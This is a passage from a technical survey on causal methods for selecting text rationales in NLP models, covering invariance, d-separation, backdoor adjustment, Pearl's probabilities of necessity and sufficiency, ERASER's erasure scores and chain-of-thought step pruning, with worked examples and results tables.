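We now add a second brand whose smell text is positive 60% of the time, with everything else the same. The table shows how often each text correctly indicates the score.

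| Text | Either score, first brand | Positive text, second brand | Negative text, second brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Closing verdict | 0.900 | 0.926 | 0.867 |
| Palate | 0.900 | 0.912 | 0.883 |

The second brand gets a positive score with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. By Bayes' rule, a positive verdict then indicates a positive score with probability

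0.58 × 0.9 / (0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1) = 0.926.

Inferring the score from the verdict, unlike inferring it from the smell text, depends on how common positive scores are, because the verdict is an effect of the score.

### From invariance to a training game

Each brand in the example is an *environment*, a subset of the data in which features occur with different frequencies while the causes of the label work in the same way. Chang and colleagues keep the mutual information criterion but add a constraint. If *Y* is the label, *Z* the selected text and *E* the environment, the selector should

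maximise *I*(*Y*; *Z*) subject to *Y* ⊥ *E* | *Z*.

Under this constraint, once we know the selected text, learning the brand does not further reduce our uncertainty about the score, so *H*(*Y*|*Z*, *E*) = *H*(*Y*|*Z*).

To enforce it, they train two predictors. Both read the selected text, but only one also receives the environment. If *L*<sub>i</sub> is the loss of the predictor without the environment and *L*<sub>e</sub> the loss of the one with it, the selector minimises

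*L*<sub>i</sub> + λ*h*(*L*<sub>i</sub> − *L*<sub>e</sub>),

where *h* is an increasing function, such as *h*(*t*) = *t*. If both predictors are flexible enough and fully trained, their losses equal *H*(*Y*|*Z*) and *H*(*Y*|*Z*, *E*). Extra information cannot increase uncertainty on average, so the gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the constraint holds. The selector cooperates with the first predictor and competes with the second, which widens the gap whenever it finds a use for the environment. Training alternates between the players.

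With equal numbers of reviews from the two brands, the gap for the closing verdict is only about 0.0017 bits. Over the pooled reviews, the verdict predicts the score better than the smell text does by nearly the same amount, so with *h*(*t*) = *t*, λ must be at least about 1 before the selector prefers the smell text. The average loss on a batch of a few hundred reviews fluctuates by much more than the gap, so in practice the environments need to differ more than these two brands do.

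### What the minimax theorem guarantees

Chang and colleagues also prove that the smell text is the safest choice for unfamiliar data. They assume unlimited training data, a predictor that doesn't receive the environment and can represent any relationship, and training that reaches the best possible solution. They also assume that their causal graph is right and that the score depends on the smell text in the same way everywhere. A new environment may then change how often the smell text is positive, how the verdict relates to the score, and how the palate text relates to the rest. Of all possible selections from the three texts, the smell text alone has the lowest worst-case loss:

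*X*<sub>1</sub> = argmin<sub>*Z*</sub> max<sub>π</sub> *L*<sub>test</sub>(*Z*; π),

where *X*<sub>1</sub> is the smell text and π stands for everything the new environment may change.

The proof uses an environment in which the verdict and the palate text carry no information about the score. A predictor that learned to use them gains nothing from them there, so its loss can't be lower than the uncertainty about the score that remains given the smell text. The loss of a predictor that uses only the smell text doesn't depend on the other two texts, so changing them can't raise it in any environment.

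In the example, a predictor trained on the smell text and the verdict from the first brand has a loss of 0.26 bits, compared with 0.47 for one trained on the smell text alone. If verdicts become coin flips in a new environment, the first predictor's loss rises to 0.83 bits, while the second's stays at 0.47. Excluding the verdict therefore reduces accuracy as long as the verdict remains reliable. The theorem also does not show that the available training environments vary enough for the selector to choose the smell text.

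### Tests on film and beer reviews

A test of this method used the film reviews with planted commas and full stops, treating each half of the training data as one environment. The original design selected the planted mark in over three-quarters of the test reviews, but the invariant method never did. The invariant method was 87.05% accurate on those reviews, nearly 15 points better than the original design. On the validation reviews, where the mark was uninformative, it was 86.65% accurate, nearly eight points better.

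Chang and colleagues left the complement predictor out of this comparison because it would obviously fail. It forces the selector to put all the predictive text in the rationale, including shortcuts such as the marks, because any predictive text left unselected would help the complement predictor.

For the beer reviews, they defined environments by the errors of a linear regression rather than by brand. The regression predicted the target aspect's score from the other aspect scores, leaving out the overall score. The quarter of reviews with the smallest errors formed one environment and the next quarter the other, with 5,000 reviews sampled from each. Validation reviews came from the half with the largest errors, where the aspects were least correlated. The table gives F1 against the annotators' markings, in per cent.

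| Aspect | Words selected | Original design | With complement predictor | Invariant method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10 | 8.07 | 9.50 | 29.43 |
| Appearance | 20 | 12.31 | 14.47 | 53.48 |
| Appearance | 30 | 29.29 | 14.03 | 60.70 |
| Aroma | 10 | 20.30 | 32.57 | 32.36 |
| Aroma | 20 | 34.25 | 35.81 | 42.62 |
| Aroma | 30 | 48.02 | 39.67 | 53.75 |
| Palate | 10 | 21.40 | 10.65 | 24.86 |
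| Palate | 20 | 21.60 | 22.63 | 48.00 |
| Palate | 30 | 24.47 | 28.18 | 33.87 |

The gains are large for appearance and for palate at 20 words, but there is no gain over the complement predictor for aroma at 10 words. Several other gains are only three to seven points, and with one result per setting, it is hard to know how many would recur in a second run.

Validation accuracy would not have revealed the difference. When 20 words were selected for the appearance aspect, the model with the complement predictor was the most accurate (82.56%, against 81.30% for the invariant method), although its F1 was 14.47. Chang and colleagues also showed people the selected words and asked which aspect they were about. For every aspect and length, people guessed correctly most often with the words selected by the invariant method.

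### Conditional independence without environments

*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) looks for causal text without dividing the data into environments. In its graph, a brand's reputation influences both the smell text and the taste text, and the smell text determines the smell label. If each link holds with probability 0.9, the taste text predicts the smell label correctly 75.6% of the time, although neither affects the other.

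The path from the taste text to the label goes back to the brand, then forward through the smell text. *D-separation* is a rule for reading independence from such a graph. Two variables are independent given the variables we condition on, meaning those whose values we treat as known, if every path between them is blocked. A path is blocked if we condition on an intermediate step in a causal chain or on a common cause. It is also blocked at a common effect, unless we condition on that effect or anything it influences. Here, conditioning on the smell text blocks the only path, so the taste text adds no information about the label once the smell text is known.

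Liu and colleagues prove that the selected text contains all the direct causes of the label exactly when it d-separates the unselected text from the label. The proof assumes that the label does not influence any of the text. The whole review also satisfies the condition, so they need a length penalty to keep the selection short. The selector minimises

KL(*P*(*Y*|*X*) ‖ *P*(*Y*|*Z*)),

where *X* is the full review. This measures how much the prediction changes when only the selected text is available. A single predictor estimates both distributions, learning the label from full reviews and from selected text, while the selector learns only to reduce the difference between them.

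Averaged over reviews, the divergence equals *H*(*Y*|*Z*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*). The data fix the second term, so minimising the divergence means minimising *H*(*Y*|*Z*), as the mutual information criterion does. Although Liu and colleagues present their criterion as an alternative to mutual information, both would choose the same text given perfect predictors and the same length limit. Even in their example, an ideal mutual information selector would choose the smell text, which predicts the label 90% of the time. Any advantage must therefore come from training, and they argue that ordinary training gets stuck on second-best text.

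One of their experiments supports this. They first trained the selector to encode the label in whether it picked the first word, stopping when this code was about 65%, 70% or 75% accurate, and then trained the whole model to predict palate. The original design's F1 fell from 42.7 to 10.8 and then 8.8, while its prediction accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 87.6%. With the new objective, F1 was 62.6, 61.4 and 63.1. A perfect code for the label would still minimise the divergence, but training the predictor on full reviews as well evidently makes that outcome less likely.

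The objective also made larger language models easier to use. For beer appearance, replacing a small recurrent network with the pretrained model BERT reduced the original design's F1 from 72.3 to 14.7 but raised the new method's from 80.1 to 87.1. Liu and colleagues warn that results with pretrained models are very sensitive to training settings and recommend testing such claims on small models until someone understands why.

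This selector is meant to select text that reproduces the full-text prediction, similar to how Lei and colleagues originally defined a rationale. If the predictor relies on the palate sentence when given the full review, selecting that sentence too can help reproduce the prediction.

### Treating spurious text as noise

Adding a penalty for spurious text to the mutual information criterion creates a problem of balance. If the penalty is too weak, the selector still prefers spurious text to irrelevant text. If it is too strong, the selector may settle on irrelevant text, which incurs no penalty. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, avoid the problem by looking at the text left behind. They maximise

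KL(*P*(*Y*|*X*) ‖ *P*(*Y*|*X*<sub>−*Z*</sub>)),

where *X*<sub>−*Z*</sub> is the review without the selected text. Removing the taste text does not change what we can infer about the smell label, because the smell text is still there. Removing the bottling date changes nothing either. The table compares the two criteria in the example with the brand's reputation.

| Selected text | Mutual information with the label (bits) | Change after removing it (bits) |
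|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Taste | 0.20 | 0 |
| Bottling date | 0 | 0 |

If a selector initially picks the bottling date, switching to the taste text improves its score under the first criterion but not under the second, so the first criterion removes one way for training to go wrong.

Repetition may cause a different problem. If a reviewer praises the aroma in two sentences that say the same thing, removing either one leaves the other, so neither scores well alone. The selector has to find both, and together they may exceed the length limit.

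The predictor in this procedure also learns from full reviews and from the text left after selection, and no predictor reads only the selected text. Liu and colleagues say they aim to explain the connection between a text and its label, rather than the output of a specific model, so a reader shouldn't take these rationales as evidence of what a particular classifier relied on.

### Adjusting for the confounder

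If the brand's reputation makes the taste text and the smell label move together, another option is to adjust for the brand. *Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning* (2022) gives the general formulas. For taste text *T*, smell label *Y* and reputation *U*, ordinary prediction uses

*P*(*Y*|*T*) = Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *P*(*Y*|*T*, *u*) *P*(*u*|*T*),

whereas *backdoor adjustment* uses

*P*(*Y*|do(*T*)) = Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *P*(*Y*|*T*, *u*) *P*(*u*).

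The two formulas differ in the last factor. Positive taste text usually comes from a reputable brand, so the first formula gives such brands more weight. The second weights brands by how common they are overall, as if someone had set the taste text without regard to the brand. In the example, the smell label is positive with probability 0.82 for reputable brands and 0.18 for others. The first formula gives 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756 for positive taste text. The second gives 0.82 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.5, which correctly shows that the taste text has no effect. The same adjustment leaves the smell text's figure at 0.9.

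Yue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Rationalization*, apply the idea to both the selector and the predictor. They describe a criminal case in which a defendant punched a man over a trivial matter. The man fell, hit his head and died in hospital, although the defendant had tried to resuscitate him. The correct charge is manslaughter, but a network readily predicts intentional homicide, which is more common and often appears with words about violence and death. It then fails to use the words that indicate negligence.

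The adjustment requires the confounder's values, which the data rarely contain. Yue and colleagues use the set of labels instead, arguing that the labels partly reflect the confounder. They learn one vector for each label and weight it by the label's frequency and its similarity to each word. For beer appearance, two vectors therefore represent the confounder, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones. Two beers with the same label can come from different breweries, so this does not hold the brewery fixed. The method may still help, but the backdoor formula does not establish that its rationales are causal.

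They adjust the predictor as well as the selector because a selector that has to pick more text than it needs may fill the remainder with shortcuts. On palate, classification improved steadily with longer selections when they adjusted both, but improved slowly and sometimes got worse when they adjusted only the selector.

### How much the methods improve on the original design

The later papers use the full, correlated beer data. The table gives F1 for appearance when the selector keeps about 10%, 20% or 30% of the text.

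| Method | Source of the figures | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | Yue and colleagues | 23.6 | 42.0 | 30.5 |
| Original design | Liu and colleagues (2024) | 60.0 | 73.5 | 70.3 |
| Invariance | Yue and colleagues | 36.2 | 62.8 | 53.4 |
| Backdoor adjustment | Yue and colleagues | 54.6 | 68.6 | 60.8 |
| D-separation | Liu and colleagues (2023) | 63.9 | 82.3 | 73.4 |
| Noise criterion | Liu and colleagues (2024) | 65.7 | 84.1 | 73.5 |

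The two rows for the original design differ by up to 40 points, more than most of the differences between methods. With the 2024 figures, the original design beats both invariance and backdoor adjustment at every length. Yue and colleagues trained on about 20 positive appearance reviews for every negative one, while the 2023 and 2024 papers balanced the classes, which may explain part of the gap. Those later papers copied the figures for invariance and backdoor adjustment from Yue and colleagues, so the table does not show how either method would perform if trained as in those later papers.

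The d-separation method's lead at 10% shrinks from 40.3 points to 3.9 against the stronger baseline. The noise criterion beats d-separation by as much as 10.4 points, for palate at 10%, but by only 0.1 for palate or appearance at 30%. These results, averaged over five runs, suggest a real but modest benefit in most settings.

Invariance sometimes does worse than even the weaker baseline. For aroma, Yue and colleagues report 37.5 for invariance versus 43.5 for the original design at 20%, and 33.8 versus 36.4 at 30%. They could not reproduce Chang and colleagues' data split, so this is not a direct replication, but it suggests that the method depends heavily on how the data is split.

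### A verdict written because of the score

The methods differ most in how they treat the closing verdict, because their causal graphs relate it to the score differently. Chang and colleagues draw an arrow from the score to the verdict. The d-separation proof rules out any such arrow, on the grounds that annotators read a finished text and then assign a label. Many datasets are labeled this way, but Chang and colleagues say the beer reviewers gave the scores themselves.

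If the score does influence the verdict, the smell text no longer makes the two independent. A selector that minimises dependence then has to include the verdict as well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that without their assumption, the theorem guarantees only that the text d-separating the rest from the label contains all the direct causes; it may also contain effects. Their examples of such failures are images edited after labelling and data collection that depends on earlier labels. They don't mention reviews.

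The noise criterion has the same difficulty. In Chang and colleagues' example, removing the verdict changes the prediction exactly as much as removing the smell text, because the two are interchangeable in the data from the first brand. Backdoor adjustment doesn't help either, because the verdict is linked directly to the score and the link remains after adjusting for the brand.

Invariance can exclude the verdict only with the right environments. The two brands in the example rule out selecting the verdict alone, but not selecting it together with the smell text. When the smell text and verdict are both positive, the score is positive with probability 0.988 for either brand, so the pair satisfies the constraint. The pair also carries 0.74 bits of information about the score, compared with 0.53 for the smell text alone, so the selector should choose the pair if the length limit allows it.

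The constraint rules out the pair only if the link between verdict and score varies across brands. Suppose verdicts match scores 90% of the time for one brand and 80% for another. When both texts are positive, the probability of a positive score is 0.988 for the first brand and 0.973 for the second. When the smell text is positive and the verdict negative, it is 0.50 for the first and 0.69 for the second. The pair therefore violates the constraint, but the smell text alone still satisfies it. The punctuation planted in the film reviews was similar, since it depended on the label and its reliability differed between the two halves.

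A more basic difficulty arises if the beer's actual smell determines both the smell text and the score. Suppose each matches the actual smell with probability 0.947, so that the text and the score still agree 90% of the time. If 60% of a second brand's beers smell good, the score is positive with probability 0.915 when the smell text is positive, and negative with probability 0.878 when the text is negative. These shifts from 0.9 are about as large as those for the palate text in the original example, so a strict test of invariance would reject the smell sentence as well. The method is better justified when people assign labels by reading the text than when the reviewer also gives the score.

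### Links that stay the same everywhere

The invariance constraint cannot detect a spurious link that is equally strong in every environment. If the planted mark had matched the label 90% of the time in both halves of the film reviews, information about which half a review came from would not have helped the second predictor, and the selector would have incurred no penalty for choosing the mark. The test's success depended on splitting the reviews into halves where the mark's link to the label was known to differ in strength.

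Such a split often requires knowing something about the spurious features. For the beer reviews, Chang and colleagues used the scores of the other aspects, which a dataset with a single label would not contain. Liu and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Lin and colleagues that it is nearly impossible to eliminate every non-causal feature by dividing a dataset. Removing one known shortcut is more realistic.

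Invariance also does not stop the selector from creating its own links between text and label in clean data, a problem Liu and colleagues described in 2025. If the selector shows a comma only in positive reviews, the comma predicts the label equally well for every brand.

Researchers have also applied invariance to graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds. The rationale is then a part of the graph, and once that part is known, knowing the environment should not help predict the label. The penalty for scattered words needs a replacement because the parts of a graph have no reading order. Liu and colleagues cite *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, by Wu and colleagues (2022), as evidence that predictors trained on extracted rationales can generalise better. This is useful, but a predictor could also generalise better by dropping one harmful shortcut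 while keeping others.

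## Rationales tested for necessity and sufficiency

Constraints based on invariance or independence restrict which text a selector may pick, but they do not test whether any particular word matters. A more direct test is to remove the word, or remove everything else, and check whether the answer changes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined necessity and sufficiency as probabilities of counterfactual events, and later researchers trained selectors to pick words for which these probabilities are high.

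### Pearl's three probabilities

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, consider a cause and an effect that each either occur or do not. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, use smoking and cancer as the example. Let *x* mean that a person smokes and *y* that the person has cancer, with *x*′ and *y*′ for the opposites. A subscript marks an intervention, so *y*<sub>*x*</sub> means that the person would have cancer if made to smoke. The three probabilities are

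PN = *P*(*y*′<sub>*x*′</sub> | *x*, *y*)

PS = *P*(*y*<sub>*x*</sub> | *x*′, *y*′)

PNS = *P*(*y*<sub>*x*</sub>, *y*′<sub>*x*′</sub>).

The *probability of necessity*, PN, is the probability that a smoker with cancer would have stayed healthy had they not smoked. The *probability of sufficiency*, PS, is the probability that a healthy non-smoker would have developed cancer had they smoked. The *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, PNS, is the share of the whole population who would have cancer if they smoked but not if they didn't. Everyone in that share is currently either a smoker with cancer (*x*, *y*) or a non-smoker without it (*x*′, *y*′), so PNS = *P*(*x*, *y*) PN + *P*(*x*′, *y*′) PS.

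Even a perfect experiment usually cannot determine these values. Take an invented drug trial in which half the patients recover with the drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing for anyone, in which case PNS is 0. Or half the patients may recover only with it and the other half only without it, in which case PNS is 0.5. The trial would give the same result either way. Without confounding, Tian and Pearl show that the data imply only the bounds

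max[0, *P*(*y*|*x*) − *P*(*y*|*x*′)] ≤ PNS ≤ min[*P*(*y*|*x*), *P*(*y*′|*x*′)].

Calculating PNS exactly requires a further assumption. One is *monotonicity*, that the cause never prevents the effect, which here means that no patient recovers only without the drug. PNS then equals the lower bound, *P*(*y*|*x*) − *P*(*y*|*x*′), which is 0 in the trial. Watson and Beckers instead consider the case where recovery is truly random and no hidden trait of the patient influences it. The patient's outcomes with and without the drug are then independent, and PNS is *P*(*y*|*x*) × *P*(*y*′|*x*′), or 0.25. PNS in the same trial could therefore be 0, 0.25 or 0.5, depending on what we assume about how recovery comes about.

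### A labeller who marks words

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, adapt these definitions to selected text. They imagine a labeller who reads a review, marks the important words, then goes back to the marked words and decides on a label. In symbols,

*X* = *f*(*N*<sub>*X*</sub>), *Z* = *g*(*X*, *N*<sub>*Z*</sub>), *Y* = *h*(*Z* ⊙ *X*, *N*<sub>*Y*</sub>).

Here *X* is the text, *Z* is a mask with a 1 for each marked word, *Z* ⊙ *X* is the marked text and *Y* is the label. The *N* terms stand for random influences. The selector is meant to learn *g* and the predictor to learn *h*.

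The score of a marked word *j*, CPNS<sub>*j*</sub>, is the probability that the label would be *y* if the word were marked and not *y* if it were unmarked, with the text and all other marks unchanged. The score of a whole selection is the geometric mean of its words' scores, so a long selection doesn't score low merely because many numbers below 1 are multiplied together.

Computing the score from data requires three assumptions. *Consistency* means that the recorded label is the one the labeller's actual marks would produce. *Ignorability* means that, given the text, the choice of marks provides no further information about how the labeller would judge any particular selection. Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the text contains all the relevant information. *Monotonicity* here means that unmarking a correctly marked word can never turn a wrong label into the right one.

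Under all three assumptions, they prove that

CPNS<sub>*j*</sub> = *P*(*Y* = *y* | word *j* marked) − *P*(*Y* = *y* | word *j* unmarked),

where both probabilities also depend on the text and the remaining marks. Without monotonicity, this difference, or zero if it is negative, is only a lower bound. Suppose the label is *y* with probability 0.9 when the word is marked and 0.3 when it is not. The label is then something other than *y* with probability 0.7 when the word is unmarked. Two events with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 must occur together with probability at least 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6, and at most 0.7. Zhang and colleagues use the lower bound in training because they don't expect monotonicity always to hold.

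### Training by switching words off

To estimate the score, the procedure runs the predictor on the selected words, switches off one of them and runs the predictor again. The estimate is the drop in the probability of the correct label. Testing every selected word would be slow, so the procedure tests a random sample, equal in size to 5% of the review. For a review of 90 words, that is four or five words. Training then minimises

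cross-entropy + λ × length penalty − μ × average of log(CPNS<sub>*j*</sub> + 1).

The 1 keeps the logarithm finite when a score is zero. Its size affects the optimisation, although Zhang and colleagues say it does not. For example, a selection whose two words score 0.9 and 0 has a lower geometric mean than one whose words both score 0.2 (0 against 0.2), but a higher average in the training objective (0.32 against 0.18). Training can therefore favour a selection that contains a useless word next to a strong one, even though the definition gives that selection a score of zero.

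The procedure also only switches off words that were selected, so this part of the objective gives no direct signal that the selector has missed a relevant word.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the score on simulated data with three numerical features. The first two determined the label, and the third was a noisy copy of the first. All three features together predicted the label as well as the correct two, but the correct two had the highest average score. For this simulation they fitted a new logistic regression to each set of features, whereas the neural version uses the same predictor before and after the deletion.

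### Results on reviews and medical claims

The table gives results, in per cent, when each method selects 10% of a beer review. For the last two columns, Zhang and colleagues added a comma or full stop to the start of each training and validation review, choosing the mark to match the label 80% of the time. They counted how often each method selected the mark.

| Method | F1, appearance | F1, aroma | F1, palate | Planted marks selected, aroma | Planted marks selected, palate |
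|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 20.0 | 27.6 | 22.8 | 97.4 | 55.7 |
| Hard and soft selection combined | 25.9 | 29.8 | 25.4 | 60.7 | 39.7 |
| Shared encoder | 23.7 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 41.2 | 11.6 |
| Invariance | 26.7 | 28.3 | 23.8 | 40.3 | 7.2 |
| Full method minus the causal term | 26.8 | 30.1 | 23.6 | 97.6 | 23.2 |
| Full method | 28.0 | 39.0 | 26.5 | 37.9 | 3.0 |

In the shared-encoder method, the selector and predictor use the same network to read text. The last two rows give the most informative comparison because they differ only in the causal term. Adding the term raised F1 by 8.9 points for aroma, but by only 1.2 for appearance and 2.9 for palate. The appearance gain is about the size of the standard deviation over five runs, and each test set has only 200 reviews. When Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for selecting scattered words to every method, their method still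 had the highest F1 for all three aspects, including 49.1 for aroma against 41.2 for the next best.

The causal term also greatly reduced the selection of planted marks, although the full method still picked more than a third of them for aroma. Invariance and the shared encoder came close to that figure without a necessity score. The comparison may be unfair to invariance, because the public dataset lacked the aspect scores that Chang and colleagues had used to divide the reviews into environments, and Zhang and colleagues had to use predicted scores instead.

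Their appendix weakens the case for the method further, because its advantage in F1, at least, evidently depends on how carefully one tunes the competing model. After they halved the shared encoder's training time, its F1 on the reviews with planted marks rose to 39.0 for aroma and 32.6 for palate, compared with 37.8 and 23.8 for the full method. Its accuracy was lower than the full method's for aroma (78.0%, against 85.0%) but higher for palate (76.3%, against 73.0%). They don't report how often the retuned model selected the marks.

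Zhang and colleagues also used insurance claims to identify patients with geographic atrophy, an eye disease that destroys part of the retina. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The full method scored 84.3%, a negligible gain over the shared encoder (84.2%) and the version without the causal term (84.0%). The dataset has no annotated rationales, so the evidence about explanations consists of examples. For one patient, the full method picked two conditions that they describe as strong risk factors, visual-field defects and an irregular heartbeat, but also hip pain. The version without the causal term also picked both risk factors.

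### Whose label, and whose probability?

The theorem concerns a labeller who marks words before deciding. The beer data contain no such marks, and according to Chang and colleagues the reviewers scored the beers themselves. The selector's choices are therefore used in place of a labeller's marks.

Even with a real labeller, we may have no data for one of the two probabilities. If labellers always mark the word "rancid" in a certain review, we never see what label they would give that review with "rancid" unmarked, so the predictor has to extrapolate from other reviews. Ignorability doesn't solve this, because it doesn't guarantee that both kinds of marking occur.

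Monotonicity is also doubtful. A labeller who knows nothing about gueuze might take "funk" as a complaint and give a wrong label, when ignoring the word would have led to the right one. Using the lower bound is a sensible response, but as the drug trial illustrates, a word with a lower bound of zero can still affect some people's labels.

The biggest gap is between the labeller's probabilities and the predictor's. Suppose the predictor has learned to use a planted comma, and gives the correct label a probability of 0.80 with the comma and 0.55 without it (invented numbers). The comma then scores 0.25, although no labeller would change the label because of it. So the estimate need not be a lower bound on anything about the labeller, and a high score doesn't rule out a shortcut. The method did select fewer planted marks, but the theorem doesn't explain why. Perhaps the mark changed the predictor's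 output less than words about aroma did.

Zhang and colleagues' results contain another sign of this gap. The shared encoder had the lowest score for necessity and sufficiency of all the methods they compared on the ordinary beer reviews, yet it avoided planted marks much better than the version without the causal term. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it selects more conservatively, but this is hard to reconcile with an evaluation in which every method selects the same share of the text.

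The estimate is easier to defend as a statement about the predictor's output. We can observe both outcomes for a trained predictor, so we don't need to assume monotonicity. The estimate then measures how much deleting one word changes the predictor's probability while the selector's other choices stay fixed. Deleting the word from the review itself might also change those choices.

### Two sentences that each suffice

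Repeated evidence, which can mislead the noise criterion, is also a problem when we test words one at a time. In another invented case, a review praises the aroma in two sentences, and the model gives a positive smell score the following probabilities:

| Sentences present | Probability of a positive score |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 |
| Either one | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.50 |

Removing either sentence alone lowers the probability by 0.01, so each looks unnecessary when the other is present. Removing both lowers it by 0.45. A reader who tested the sentences separately would conclude that the model ignores both, when it relies almost entirely on having at least one.

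If we apply Zhang and colleagues' score to sentences instead of words, selecting both sentences gives a geometric mean of 0.01, while selecting one gives 0.94 − 0.50 = 0.44. With their setting of μ = 0.1, the loss before the length penalty is 0.050 for both sentences and 0.025 for one, so training would push the selector to drop a sentence. This fits their stated aim of efficient rationales without redundant text. But a reader who sees only one sentence may wrongly expect a full-text model to change its answer if that sentence is removed.

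Testing combinations would reveal the redundancy, but a selection of *r* words has 2<sup>*r*</sup> − 1 alternatives in which at least one word is dropped. For nine words, about 10% of a typical beer review in this dataset, that is 511 alternatives. Zhang and colleagues avoid testing them all by assuming that words do not interact, or that their interactions are uniform across the text. Neither assumption holds when a text contains redundant sentences, because these interact strongly and most other pairs do not.

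The Shapley values that Chen and colleagues studied instead split the credit equally. Whichever sentence is added first contributes 0.44 and the other contributes 0.01, so each receives the average, 0.225. Neither sentence looks irrelevant, but 0.225 doesn't predict the effect of removing one or both. A rationale would have to state that either sentence alone is enough.

### The erasure scores of ERASER

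DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets with evidence marked by people and proposed two scores that test a rationale as a whole. Let *m*(*x*)<sub>*j*</sub> be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class *j* on the full text *x*, let *r* be the rationale and let *x*∖*r* be the text without it. Then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*)<sub>*j*</sub> − *m*(*x*∖*r*)<sub>*j*</sub>

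sufficiency = *m*(*x*)<sub>*j*</sub> − *m*(*r*)<sub>*j*</sub>.

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing it makes the model less confident. It has *low* sufficiency, because the model is about as confident with the rationale alone as with the full text. A rationale with one of the two sentences has comprehensiveness 0.01, and a rationale with both has 0.45. If the rest of the review has no effect, their sufficiency scores are 0.01 and 0.

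For methods that rank words instead of selecting them, DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the resulting changes. The table gives results for film reviews and for FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against source texts. Within each dataset, the model is the same and only the ranking differs. Attention ranks words by the model's internal weights, and gradients rank them by how sensitive the output is to small changes in the words' vectors. LIME runs the model on many altered versions of the text and fits a simple model to the outputs.

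| Ranking | Comprehensiveness, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Comprehensiveness, FEVER | Sufficiency, FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

On FEVER, attention did no better than a random ranking. LIME did best on both datasets, but it has some advantage because it builds its ranking from the same kind of operation that the test uses.

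On a dataset of medical trial reports, attention scored 0.506 for agreement with the annotators' marks, while LIME scored 0.014. But removing the words that attention ranked highest left the model's confidence almost unchanged (comprehensiveness −0.002). The model was not very good at this task, so its confidence may not have depended much on any small set of words.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency resemble Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, but they measure changes in the model's confidence, which can fall from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the predicted class. They also concern the class the model predicted, even if it was wrong. Pearl's probability of necessity for the correct label would not apply to a wrong prediction, because it covers only cases where the effect, here the model predicting the correct label, occurred.

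The two notions of sufficiency differ more sharply. Pearl starts with a case where both the cause and the effect are absent, then adds the cause. For the beer reviews, that means adding praise for the aroma to a review that has none and gets a negative prediction. ERASER starts with a review that gets a positive prediction and removes everything except the praise. Praise could easily be sufficient by ERASER's test and insufficient by Pearl's, because a review full of complaints might still get a negative prediction after one sentence of praise is added.

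### Text with pieces missing

All of these tests assume that the output changes because the model loses the information in the deleted words. But a model trained on whole reviews probably had no training examples with every tenth word missing, so its confidence may drop simply because the input is unlike its training data.

Some ERASER results are hard to interpret for this reason. On the trial reports, which average nearly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), several rankings produced negative sufficiency scores, meaning the model was more confident when given only a fragment than when given the whole report. Removing irrelevant text may have helped the model, or it may behave erratically on fragments. On a dataset whose inputs average 16 tokens, even LIME's ranking had a poor sufficiency score of 0.389, which is unsurprising when the top 1% or 5% of an input is at most one token.

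One remedy is to retrain the model on the reduced text. DeYoung and colleagues note that ROAR, a similar test by Hooker and colleagues, does this for each fraction removed, whereas their own scores reuse the existing model. Retraining gets the model used to the gaps, but it changes what the test measures. If we remove one of the two sentences about aroma from every review and retrain, the new model will learn to use the other. We then learn that the remaining text still predicts the label, but not what the original model relied on.

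Select-then-predict models have less of this problem because their predictors are trained on fragments. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, the fragments before and after a deletion also differ by only one word. A predictor can still respond oddly to an unusual combination of words, but this comparison is safer than one that gives fragments to a model trained on full text.

### Steps in a chain of reasoning

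Language models often write out intermediate steps before an answer, which researchers call *chain-of-thought* reasoning. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests which of those steps the answer needs. A model replaces a step with a different one, rather than deleting it, and continues from there, so the altered chain still reads naturally.

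They count the full chain as sufficient if it leads to the correct answer. If it always does so, the probability that a step is both necessary and sufficient simplifies to

PNS = 1 − *P*(correct answer | altered chain).

If 8 out of 10 altered chains still succeed, the step scores 0.2. In practice, another model rates the altered chains for coherence and logic as well as for the answer, so the step's score is not purely the chance of a wrong answer. The procedure keeps steps that score above a threshold and drops the rest.

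One of their examples is the sum 99² + 99 + 1. A chain might compute 99² as 9,801, add 99 to get 9,900 and add 1 to get 9,901. If we replace the first step, the model can rewrite 99² + 99 as 99 × 100 and still reach 9,901. The first step would then receive a low score even if the original answer depended on it. As with the two sentences about aroma, the step looks unnecessary because there is another way to reach the answer. The score is useful for shortening a chain, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the original answer.

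The chains got much shorter on easy problems. With Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics, the average fell from 8.1 steps to 2.0, and reported accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.0%. On difficult competition problems, the average fell only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. The accuracy gains don't mean users could prune chains the same way, because the procedure checks the chains against the known correct answer.

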